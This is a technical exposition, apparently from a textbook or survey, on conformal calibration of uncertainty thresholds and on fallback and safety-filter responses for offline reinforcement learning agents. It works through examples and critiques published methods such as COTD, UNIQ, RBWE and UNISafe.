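A detector raises an alarm when an interval is wider than some cutoff, but the width alone doesn't show where to set that cutoff. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the critics' spread about ten times larger, although no state has become less familiar. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the disagreement between dynamics models by 100. Upadhyay notes in *UNIQ* (2026) that a spread of 0.5 can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another.

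Theory is little help in choosing the threshold, because the constants in the theorems for counts are too conservative and the spread of a deep ensemble has no proven coverage rate. The designer can instead measure interval widths on familiar data held out from training and set the threshold near the top of that range.

### Split conformal calibration

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple way to do this, called split conformal prediction. It turns any heuristic measure of uncertainty, from any model, into one with a guarantee. For a detector, the procedure has four steps:

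1. Set part of the dataset aside before training.
2. Train the ensemble on the rest, and compute a score, such as the critics' spread, for each of the n held-out cases.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate α, and take as the threshold the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The detector raises an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold. With 199 held-out scores and a false alarm rate of 5%, k is (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score and nine scores lie above it.

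Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 held-out scores. With 19, the threshold is the largest score. With 18, it would have to be the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold guarantees that rate.

### Why the bound holds

The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are their scores if the detector scores every case with the same fixed function.

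If no two scores are equal, we can rank the 199 held-out scores and the score of one new familiar case from 1 to 200. Because the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of these ranks. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) presents this step as the core of the argument. The new score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least 190 held-out scores are below it, so its rank must be between 191 and 200. Those are ten of the 200 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%.

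For any n, the same count gives

P(false alarm) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α

Ties can only lower this probability. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, but it does require that the ensemble was not trained on the held-out cases. If it had been, its members would probably agree more closely on those cases than on a new one, and the new score would tend to rank too high.

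The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. The false alarm rate for a threshold fixed from one set may be higher or lower. Marques (2023) studies how this rate varies in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. For independent cases with continuous scores, the rate follows a beta distribution. With 199 scores, its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, so the actual rate could easily be 3% or 7%. With 1,999 scores, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points.

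### What the bound leaves open

Conformal calibration bounds the false alarm rate on data like the calibration data, but it does not bound the detection rate on OOD states. If a detector used a random number as its score, calibration could still hold its false alarm rate to 5%, but it would also detect only 5% of OOD states. Angelopoulos and Bates similarly note that the guarantee for prediction sets holds for any score, but the sets' usefulness depends mostly on the score.

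Calibration also doesn't change the order of the scores, so if five critics agree on a badly wrong value at an unfamiliar state, their spread is small and stays below any reasonable threshold. To bound the detection rate in the same way, a designer would need a sample of the OOD states the agent will meet. Römer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a guarantee on catching failures with their own detector would require data on failures, which they chose not to assume they had.

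A calibrated threshold can still work well in practice. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrated a threshold on the disagreement of a dynamics ensemble using held-out offline data. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a region that none of its 1,000 training runs had entered. A safety monitor trained with the calibrated threshold recognized 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognized to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognized to 85%. Although the threshold suited this task, the conformal bound applies only to familiar states and does not guarantee that unfamiliar ones will be detected.

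Seo and colleagues also argue that the detector can reliably classify a transition above the threshold as OOD, because such transitions are rare in familiar data. That doesn't follow if OOD states are even rarer. If one state in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 90% of OOD states, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones among 100,000 states. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are then correct.

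The bound also applies only to the average over all familiar states. Suppose that 80% of the held-out driving states are on straight road and 20% are near a bend. If 1% of the straight-road states and 21% of the bend states exceed the threshold, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. The guarantee holds, but a driver on a winding road gets false alarms in about one in five states. *PERRY* (2025), a method for evaluating policies with the help of synthetic data, likewise warns that typical conformal methods give no guarantee for individual samples.

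### False alarms over a whole episode

Steps within an episode depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable with steps from a new episode. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 drives of 200 steps each, and the designer sets aside a random 20% of the 200,000 transitions. Nearly every held-out state then has a close neighbour in the training data, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later in the same drive. Because the ensemble has trained on almost the same state, its predictions spread too little on the held-out one. The threshold is therefore too low, and the detector's false alarm rate on new drives exceeds 5%.

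The solution is to split the data by episode, so that all 200 steps of a drive go either to training or to calibration. Even then, steps from the same drive aren't independent. Ten held-out drives give 2,000 scores, but if one drive took place in heavy rain, all 200 of its scores may be high. The effective sample size is therefore closer to ten than to 2,000.

A second problem is that long episodes give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. At a rate of 5% per step, a familiar 200-step episode has ten false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, only about one in 28,000 such episodes would have none. Alarms usually cluster, so the share of episodes with an alarm is lower than that implies, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

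Calibrating on each episode's maximum score solves both problems. The designer computes the highest score in each held-out episode and applies the conformal formula to these maxima. With 199 episodes, the threshold is the 190th smallest maximum. A new familiar episode triggers an alarm only if its maximum exceeds that threshold, so the chance of any false alarm during the episode is at most 5%. The steps within an episode can be dependent, because only the episodes have to be exchangeable. This method needs at least 19 episodes, while a union bound over 200 steps would need a per-step rate of 0.05/200, or 0.025%, and at least 3,999 independent scores to set it.

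This makes the detector less sensitive. Römer and colleagues compared threshold types on three simulated and two real robot tasks. Their failure predictor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is uncertain. With thresholds from each run's maximum, FIPER left 87% of successful runs without an alarm and caught 59% of failures. With a separate threshold for each time step, which has no guarantee for the whole run, it left 65% of successful runs without an alarm and caught 91% of failures. Some of the successful runs were under altered conditions, which the bound does not cover.

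Their small calibration sets also limited how low a false alarm rate they could guarantee. They used ten successful runs for each real task, and with ten maxima the conformal formula gives a finite threshold for a 10% false alarm rate but not for 9%. They also reused the calibration runs for training, and acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate data.

A threshold can vary over an episode and still bound the probability of a false alarm over the whole episode. This helps if uncertainty always rises at a known point, such as when a robot first touches an object. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes the average score at each step from some of the calibration runs, then uses these averages to set a threshold band that a new successful run leaves with probability at most α. The runs must be the same length, so the method extends shorter ones by repeating their last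 score.

Seo and colleagues score each held-out episode by a high quantile of its step scores, such as the 95th percentile, rather than by the maximum, and then apply the conformal formula to these quantiles. This guarantees, with probability at least 95%, for example, that a new familiar episode has no more than 5% of its steps above the threshold, or ten steps in a 200-step episode. The guarantee therefore suits an alarm that goes off only after more than ten such steps, but it does not bound the chance that a familiar episode has any step above the threshold.

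### When the learned policy differs from the behavior policy

All of these guarantees require the calibration episodes to resemble the deployed ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives such a guarantee for STAC, a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. The guarantee holds if the new run is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration runs, which the deployed policy produced. An offline agent usually has no runs from the policy it will deploy, because its calibration data comes from the behavior policy.

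The difference can raise the false alarm rate even if the learned policy visits only states in the dataset. In the driving example, if the learned policy takes a winding shortcut and spends 60% of its time near bends instead of 20%, its false alarm rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 21% = 13%, even though the dataset contains all of these states.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration score by how often the new policy encounters such cases, relative to how often they appear in the calibration data. Here, straight-road scores would count half and bend scores three times. The weighted share above the old threshold is 13%, so the designer raises the threshold until that share falls to 5%. According to *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025), researchers introduced this weighting in 2019, applied it to single decisions in 2022 and extended it to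 Markov decision processes in 2023. The method can't calibrate for states with no counterpart in the recorded data, because there are no calibration scores to reweight.

As with importance sampling, the weights can grow exponentially with episode length, which makes them hard to estimate. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, avoid this by using short segments. They want a prediction interval for the return from a given state, but that return continues beyond the end of any recording, so they add up k recorded rewards and complete the sum with a draw from a learned distribution of later returns. With a discount factor of 0.8, rewards of 2 and 1 and a drawn tail of 6 give a pseudo-return of 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 6 = 6.64. If the estimated value is 5, the score is the difference, 1.64.

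Gan and colleagues sample segments at random from the calibration data, instead of using consecutive ones, to reduce dependence. They correct for the new policy by sampling each segment with a probability proportional to its weight, which covers only k steps. They repeat the sampling 50 times and combine the resulting intervals.

These steps make the segments only approximately exchangeable, so the guarantee is weaker than the ordinary conformal one. As the calibration set grows, the coverage rate is at least

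1 − α − ½ · (average error in the weights) − √(2Lγᵏ · W)

Here L is the maximum probability density of the return, and W measures the distance between the true and learned return distributions in the worst state. If the return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, L is about 0.2. With W = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and perfect weights, a nominal 90% interval has a guaranteed coverage of only 72% for k = 1 and 79% for k = 5. Increasing k reduces reliance on the learned distribution but makes the weights harder to estimate.

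Measured coverage was much better than that, near 90% in two small artificial tasks and in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Intervals taken directly from the learned return distributions had lower coverage. But the policy changes were mild. In one task, the probability of leaving the first of two states rose from 0.4 to 0.5, and the probability of leaving the second fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The theorem also assumes that the behavior policy takes every action with some minimum probability, which excludes actions missing from the data. *PERRY* accepts some bias to get weights that it can compute in continuous tasks.

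These intervals would detect unfamiliar states poorly. In the version that Gan and colleagues test, the interval is the estimated value plus or minus one calibrated number, so it is equally wide in every state. A score for detecting unfamiliar states has to vary with the amount of data, as an ensemble's spread does.

### A detector that claims to guarantee detection

Prashant and colleagues apply conformal calibration to transitions and claim a guarantee on the detection rate. Their detector, COTD, consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. A variational autoencoder compresses the input to a probability distribution, and a conditional one also receives a second input as context. Each network in COTD reconstructs the next state, with the current state as context.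 The networks reconstruct unusual transitions much less accurately than common ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an OOD transition.

For calibration, the agent takes M steps in the training environment. Each of the N networks produces an error at every step. The detector sorts all MN errors from smallest to largest and sets the threshold to the error at rank δMN. During deployment, the detector raises an alarm if none of the N errors for a transition is below the threshold. Prashant and colleagues claim that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

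Suppose δ is 0.05, M is 1,000 and N is 5. The threshold is then the 250th smallest of 5,000 familiar errors, so on a familiar transition each network's error is below it only 5% of the time on average. The chance that at least one of the five errors is below it is between 5% and 25%, depending on how strongly the networks' errors are correlated. The detector raises an alarm in all other cases, so it flags between 75% and 95% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also makes the false positive rate high, and they use several networks to reduce false positives.

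Even this threshold doesn't guarantee detection, because it was calibrated only on errors from familiar transitions. An autoencoder may reconstruct an OOD transition well, for instance because the change is small or because the autoencoder happens to generalize to it, and then the detector raises no alarm. A guarantee would require assuming that each network's error is no more likely to be below the threshold on an OOD transition than on a familiar one. Under that assumption, the guaranteed detection rate would be 75% rather than 95%, because a small error from any one of the five networks can prevent the alarm.

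With δ = 0.95, the procedure becomes an ordinary conformal detector. The threshold is near the top of the range of errors on familiar transitions. If the calibration and test transitions are exchangeable, the false alarm rate is at most about 5% per transition, but the claimed detection guarantee also falls to 5%.

The experiments show that reconstruction error is a useful signal, whether or not the guarantee holds. For each of four simulated tasks, Prashant and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes in the unchanged environment, 500 with random perturbations to the agent's actions, and 500 with changes to physical parameters such as gravity. They report AUC, roughly the probability that an OOD case scores higher than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison includes UBOOD, which measures uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network; PEDM, which uses an ensemble of dynamics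 models; and DEXTER, which checks for unusual patterns over time.

| Task | Unfamiliar states: COTD | Unfamiliar states: UBOOD | Changed environment: COTD | Changed environment: better of PEDM and DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.706 |

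COTD's advantage is clearest for changed environments, though DEXTER did better on random perturbations in three of the four tasks. On unfamiliar states, COTD was only slightly better than UBOOD in two tasks and worse in one. In that test, the rarely visited states had unpredictable outcomes and the common states had predictable ones, so the scores don't show how much of the signal comes from missing data. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so these figures don't test the guarantee at a particular δ.

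COTD needs the next state before it can compute an error, so its alarm comes one step late. On the icy road, it could raise the alarm only after the car had failed to slow down. Prashant and colleagues found that predicting two steps ahead made detection more accurate but delayed the alarm further.

COTD also isn't an offline method as described, because the agent collects its training and calibration transitions by running its learned policy in the environment. A designer with only a fixed dataset could train the autoencoders on recorded transitions, but the autoencoders take only the current state as context, without the action. If the recorded drivers always braked before a bend and the learned policy coasts, the next state looks unusual just because the policy chose a different action. An offline version would have to include the action as context, and its calibration would still use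 the behavior policy's data.

### Calibrated caution in UNIQ

UNIQ uses held-out data to decide how cautious an offline agent should be in each state during training. It extends IQL, an algorithm that learns state values only from recorded actions. IQL fits each value as an expectile, an asymmetrically weighted average whose level is set by τ. At τ = 0.9, training penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the state's value is 5 for τ = 0.5 and 9 for τ = 0.9. A high τ therefore assumes the agent will choose nearly the best recorded action. IQL uses the same τ in every state, while UNIQ lowers it where the data seems sparse.

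UNIQ trains three value estimators at each of three expectile levels and takes the spread σ(s) of the three at level 0.7. It also sets aside 20% of the dataset and computes the Bellman residual of every held-out transition:

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

Here V is the average of the same three estimators. The residual shows how far the value of a state is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The conformal quantile q is the residual that about 90% of held-out transitions do not exceed. UNIQ divides the spread by it to get a normalized score, u(s) = σ(s)/q, and sets

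τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + exp(5(u(s) − 1)))

In most tasks, τ_min is 0.5 and τ_max is 0.9. If q is 4, a spread of 2 gives u = 0.5 and τ = 0.87, while a spread of 8 gives u = 2 and τ = 0.50. In the example with actions worth 0 and 10, this increase in spread would lower the state's value from 8.7 to 5.0. UNIQ can also subtract κ times the spread from the next state's value in its training targets.

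The conformal guarantee means that a new familiar transition has a residual above q at most about 10% of the time, but it doesn't limit how often a familiar state has a spread above q. Suppose that every step earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the three estimators output 8, 10 and 12 in every state. Their average satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so every residual is zero. The spread is 1.6 everywhere, and u is enormous even in the best-covered states. Noise, by contrast, enlarges the residuals and therefore q, which lowers u everywhere, including in unfamiliar states.

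Upadhyay states a proposition that familiar states have u above 1 with probability at most 10%, but the proof relies on a general tendency for spread and residuals to rise together. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately describes q as a global rescaling that makes spreads comparable across tasks, not a conformal guarantee for each state. Dividing every spread by q also leaves the ranking of states unchanged. To bound the false alarm rate, a designer should calibrate the threshold on the spread itself, using the maximum spread in each held-out episode.

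The calibration data in UNIQ doesn't stay independent of training either. UNIQ recomputes q every 5,000 training steps, or 200 times in a full run, and each new q affects later training of the values. Upadhyay also uses the held-out data to choose κ for each task.

On nine datasets from simulated robots, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. It beat IQL's published score on every dataset, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. On hopper-medium-replay, which contains experience the Hopper robot gathered while learning, it scored 101.6, the highest of the nine methods compared. These are averages over three random seeds.

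In the ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, the full method scores only 59.3 on hopper-medium-replay, much lower than in the main table. The ablation uses one seed, which is also one of the three in the main table. If both results came from the same setup, the other two seeds would have to average about 123, well above any score in that table. The two sets of runs must therefore differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The main table's caption describes UNIQ's scores as "on best", which might mean the best point during training.

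The evidence for calibration is also weak. Upadhyay compares the 59.3 with a score of 16.1 for a version that uses the raw spread, and concludes that calibration is critical. But the full method ran with κ = 0 and the raw version with κ = 1. With κ = 1 for both, the full method scored 13.7, slightly less than the raw version. Over the four datasets in the ablation, the full method with κ = 1 averaged 48.0 and the raw version 45.2. A version that kept τ fixed averaged about 49, so with only one seed, there is no clear sign that adapting τ to each state helped.

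## What the agent does after an alarm

The agent can use a calibrated threshold to decide when to distrust its estimates, but it still has to act. Its options depend on its current state and on what the designer has prepared.

| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe |
| Hand over to a fallback policy | The fallback works from this state |
| Call a person | The person has time to understand the situation and act |
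| Take a more cautious action | At least one action here has a reliable estimate |
| Return to familiar states | The agent knows roughly how its actions work outside the data |

A warehouse robot can usually stop safely wherever it is, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot, and a ventilator that stops will suffocate the patient. MOReL's HALT state exists only in the simulated MDP where the agent trains, so it doesn't give a deployed agent a safe way to stop.

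Responding to an alarm isn't always worthwhile. In the earlier example with one OOD state in 1,000, a detector raised 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Suppose a fallback policy loses 1 unit of return whenever it takes over in a familiar state. If it saves 100 units in each OOD state, responding to every alarm gains 9,000 units and loses about 5,000. If it saves only 20, responding gains 1,800 units and still loses about 5,000, so the agent would do better to ignore the alarms.

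### Falling back on a rule-based controller

*Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RBWE, an agent that sets the bitrate of video calls. Every 60 milliseconds, it estimates how much data the connection can carry. A low estimate reduces picture quality unnecessarily, while an estimate even slightly too high can cause severe congestion. Exploration during live calls would disrupt them, so RBWE was trained on recorded Microsoft Teams calls.

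RBWE has ten critics, trained with IQL. Before each decision, it computes the mean m and the standard deviation σ of their values for the current state and proposed action, and from these a relative spread:

U = σ / |m|

A small minimum for |m| prevents division by zero. In the driving example, U is 0.04 in the centre of the lane and 0.67 after the gust. If U exceeds 0.4, the system uses the bitrate from Google Congestion Control (GCC), a rule-based controller. GCC computes a bitrate throughout the call, so it can take over at once.

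Kai and colleagues compared RBWE with GCC and with Schaferct, an earlier offline agent, on about 400 emulated calls. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Score | RBWE | Schaferct | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, mean | 67.6 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| Overall quality, 10th percentile | 60.0 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| Video quality, mean | 82.5 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Delay, mean | 43.8 | 41.8 | 61.2 |

RBWE barely improved the average call but made the worst calls considerably better, at the cost of longer delays than GCC.

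The comparison doesn't show how much the fallback contributed, because Kai and colleagues don't report a run without it or how often the alarm went off. If the alarm never went off, the learned policy produced the whole gain. GCC on its own had the lowest 10th percentile of the three, so using it more often probably wouldn't explain the gain, although it may have helped at particular moments.

### How a constant added to the reward changes the alarm

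Dividing by the mean stops the score from changing when every reward is multiplied by ten, as a raw spread would, but adding a constant to every reward still changes it. In a task without an end, adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c for RBWE's discount factor of 0.99. All policies gain the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The critics' disagreement should also stay the same, but their mean changes, which changes the score.

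RBWE's reward is 0.2 times an audio opinion score plus 1.8 times a video opinion score. If both scores run from 1 to 5, rewards lie between 2 and 10, and values in a very long call lie between 200 and 1,000. If the critics have a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 240, U is 0.34 and the learned policy stays in control. Scoring the same opinions from 0 to 4 would lower every reward by 2 and the mean to 500. U would then be 0.48, and GCC would take over, even though the connection and the critics' disagreement had not changed.

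On the scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 700 requires a standard deviation above 280 for an alarm, which is more than a third of the whole range of values. At a mean of 300, the standard deviation only has to exceed 120. The agent therefore hands over sooner in bad calls, which a designer may want, but the score then reflects low value as well as unfamiliarity. Dividing the standard deviation by its typical value on held-out familiar data would avoid both the shift and the scaling problem.

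### Overriding the policy before it leaves the data

RBWE reacts only once its critics disagree, and by then the state may be unfamiliar to the fallback too. UNISafe, a safety filter that Seo and colleagues designed for robots, is meant to intervene earlier. Its world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change.

World models can make unfamiliar futures look familiar. In one example, a simulated car in an imagined run entered a region missing from the data and then reappeared in a safe place. Checking only the predicted state would miss this error, so UNISafe scores the whole transition. Several models each predict a distribution for the next latent state, and the score is

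u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The value of u is zero when all the models predict the same wide distribution and large when they predict narrow distributions in different places.

The filter sets each state's safety margin to the smaller of two numbers. One is a learned score that is negative at known failures, such as a toppled tower. The other is κ(ε − u), where ε is the conformally calibrated threshold and κ is a scaling factor. A transition with u above ε therefore counts as a failure, even if no failure has been observed there.

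The filter then learns a value function V for safety:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · margin(z) + γ · min{margin(z), max over a of V(z′)}

Here z is the current latent state and z′ is the next one. When γ is close to 1, V is roughly the smallest margin on the robot's best available path, so good steps can't make up for a failure as they could if V added up rewards. Before each step, the filter predicts the state that the policy's proposed action leads to. If V at that state is at or below a small positive cutoff, the robot instead takes the action with the highest safety value.

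Suppose ε = 1, κ = 1, and no known failure is near. The car's current u is 0.4, and the proposed action leads to a state with u = 0.6. From there, even with the best steering, the car must later pass through a transition with u = 1.2. The smallest margin is therefore −0.2, so the filter overrides the action even though 0.4 and 0.6 are both below the threshold. The filter would allow an alternative path on which u never exceeds 0.8, because its smallest margin is 0.2.

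Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
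| UNISafe, with variance of predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode the agent's action in more than a third of the steps. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the predicted means prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty. However, the variance of the means normally measures epistemic uncertainty, so another explanation may be that it ignores the size of the predicted noise, as MOReL's discrepancy does.

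Training the filter on examples of failure also helped. A filter trained only on successful runs had to detect failures by their unfamiliarity, and it still had a failure rate of 28%.

Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which the player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The dataset held 720 runs, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer failed with UNISafe than with a filter for known failures.

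The conformal guarantee covers the threshold for u but not the learned safety value, so it doesn't bound the failure rate. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance. After a gust has pushed the car outside the data, the filter still picks an action, but it relies on the world model's predictions where they are least reliable.

### Limiting departures from a safe policy

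A trusted policy can also limit the learned policy all the time, without waiting for an alarm. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restrict how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe policy does. The limited policy is proportional to

min{π_new(a | s), β · π_safe(a | s)}

and the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the new one. For example:

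| Policy | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| New | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Limited, β = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Limited, β = 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

To choose β, the designer needs a record of decisions made under the safe policy, each with a loss, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Each loss is weighted by the limited policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the safe policy's probability of taking it. The calculation also includes one imaginary decision with the largest possible weight and loss, to allow for the unknown next case.

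Suppose the safe policy braked 89 times, coasted 9 times and accelerated once, and only the acceleration caused a crash. With β = 2, the weights are 0.56 for braking and 5 for each of the other actions. The estimated risk is (5 + 5)/104, or 9.6%. With β = 10, the estimated risk is 29%. The method increases β from a low value and stops before the estimate first exceeds the user's tolerance, so a tolerance of 10% would permit β = 2 but not β = 10.

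If α is the tolerance and B the largest possible loss, the theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The safe policy's risk must be within the tolerance, and the agent must be able to compute both policies' probabilities. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but the practical algorithm approximates them.

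Prinster and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequence-design problems that imitate biomolecular engineering. Without the limit, over 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the constraints. With the limit, the violation rate followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 0.6 also led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

The guarantee is an average over situations, so it can hold even if the policy acts dangerously in a rare unfamiliar state. It also requires the distribution of situations to stay stable. An agent that drives differently will meet different states, so a bound for single decisions doesn't directly cover a whole drive.

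Their medical experiment uses a related calibration method to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers to health questions. The method kept the average share of false claims in the filtered answers at or below the chosen level. Deleting a claim is a simple way to abstain, but an agent that controls treatment has no equivalent, because withholding a drug is also a treatment decision.

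### Adjusting caution during deployment

An agent without a trusted policy can still choose its own actions more cautiously. Most pessimistic algorithms fix the degree of caution during training. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one value function for many degrees of caution. It takes an error probability δ as an extra input:

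Q(s, a, δ) = the largest q for which P(Q*(s, a) ≥ q) ≥ 1 − δ

Q* is the true optimal value, and the probability is over the random collection of the dataset. A smaller δ requires more certainty, which lowers the bound.

In a table of states and actions, the one-step width is α√(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the visit count and α is now a scaling factor. This example uses α = 1 and ignores uncertainty about later states. Braking has an estimated value of 5.0 from 400 visits, and coasting has 5.6 from 4 visits. With δ = 0.05, the lower bounds are 4.91 for braking and 4.73 for coasting, so the agent brakes. With δ = 0.5, the bounds are 4.96 and 5.18, so it coasts.

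Each training backup can use different confidence levels for the one-step width and the next state's value, as long as neither error probability exceeds δ. Each pair of levels gives a lower bound, and taking the highest makes the result at least as tight as using δ for both.

During deployment, the agent tests each confidence level δ on the transitions it has just observed. It compares Q(s, a, δ) with the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and favours levels with small squared errors. The printed formula instead gives more probability to levels with larger errors, probably because it lacks a minus sign.

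Hong and colleagues illustrate the method in a grid with walls and lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time during data collection but only 15% of the time during testing, which made a shorter path past the lava worth the risk. CQL stayed too cautious when its penalty was large, while the adaptive agent became less cautious over ten test runs.

They also compared it on 17 Atari games with CQL, with a version that kept δ fixed, and with an adaptive agent that switched between members of an ordinary ensemble:

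| Dataset | CQL | Fixed δ | Adaptive ensemble | Adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample | 56.9 | 56.2 | 15.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% random sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 57.2 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of training | 65.8 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 77.8 |

The confidence intervals for adaptive and fixed δ overlap on the two random samples. Adapting δ clearly helped only on the third dataset, which comes from early, weaker play.

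For tasks whose values fit in a finite table, Hong and colleagues prove that the learned value is a lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ. They leave open whether this holds for neural networks. The theorem also doesn't cover how reliable the bound is when the agent picks δ after seeing how a run unfolds.

Adaptation responds slowly to sudden danger. After an hour of accurate predictions in ordinary driving, the agent may be less cautious when the gust arrives. It can correct itself only after observing bad predictions, and a single bad prediction may cause a crash. A detector could help by lowering δ as soon as an interval widens, before the outcome is known.

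The neural-network version has to estimate visit counts, and Hong and colleagues tried applying the elliptical formula to features from the network's last layer. The formula distinguished between states, which supports using features to detect unfamiliar ones, but it failed to distinguish recorded actions from unrecorded ones at the same state.

### Training the policy to return to the data

A policy can also learn in advance how to return to familiar states. Three related methods, OSR (2023), SCAS (2024) and DASP (2026), add noise to recorded states and train the policy to move from these altered states towards the data. They need no interval, threshold or alarm, because the recovery behaviour is part of the policy.

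Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base OSR on an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to a desired next state. For each recorded transition, OSR shifts the starting state slightly, keeps the next state as the target, and trains the policy to choose actions like those of the inverse model. For example, if a recorded car was in the centre of the lane one second later, the policy should learn to steer there from slightly off-centre too.

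The training data for the inverse model also keeps the original action, which was right for the recorded state but is not exactly right for the shifted one. The difference hardly matters for a shift of 2 cm, but with the 1.5 m shift after the gust, the model would wrongly learn to steer straight ahead. The method therefore depends on small shifts.

Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by interrupting simulated robots with 5, 10 or 20 random actions. The table shows scores with no random actions and with 20. SDC is an earlier recovery method that predicts next states with a forward model.

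| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

OSR's score fell by at most about 6%, while CQL's fell by between a third and a half. After five random actions on Walker2d, CQL's score fell to 81.1. The paper reports this as a 47.3% loss, but the drop calculated from the scores is 18%.

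Returning to just any recorded state can be a mistake. If a dataset includes many falls, some recorded states come just before one. SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, therefore prefers recorded transitions that lead to more valuable states. It trains a dynamics model M and penalizes the policy by

exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

Here ŝ is the recorded state s with noise added, and s′ is the recorded next state. The squared distance is small when the policy's action leads from ŝ to s′. With the paper's α = 5, a transition that raises the value by 0.5 has a weight of 12.2, and one that lowers it by 0.5 has a weight of 0.08.

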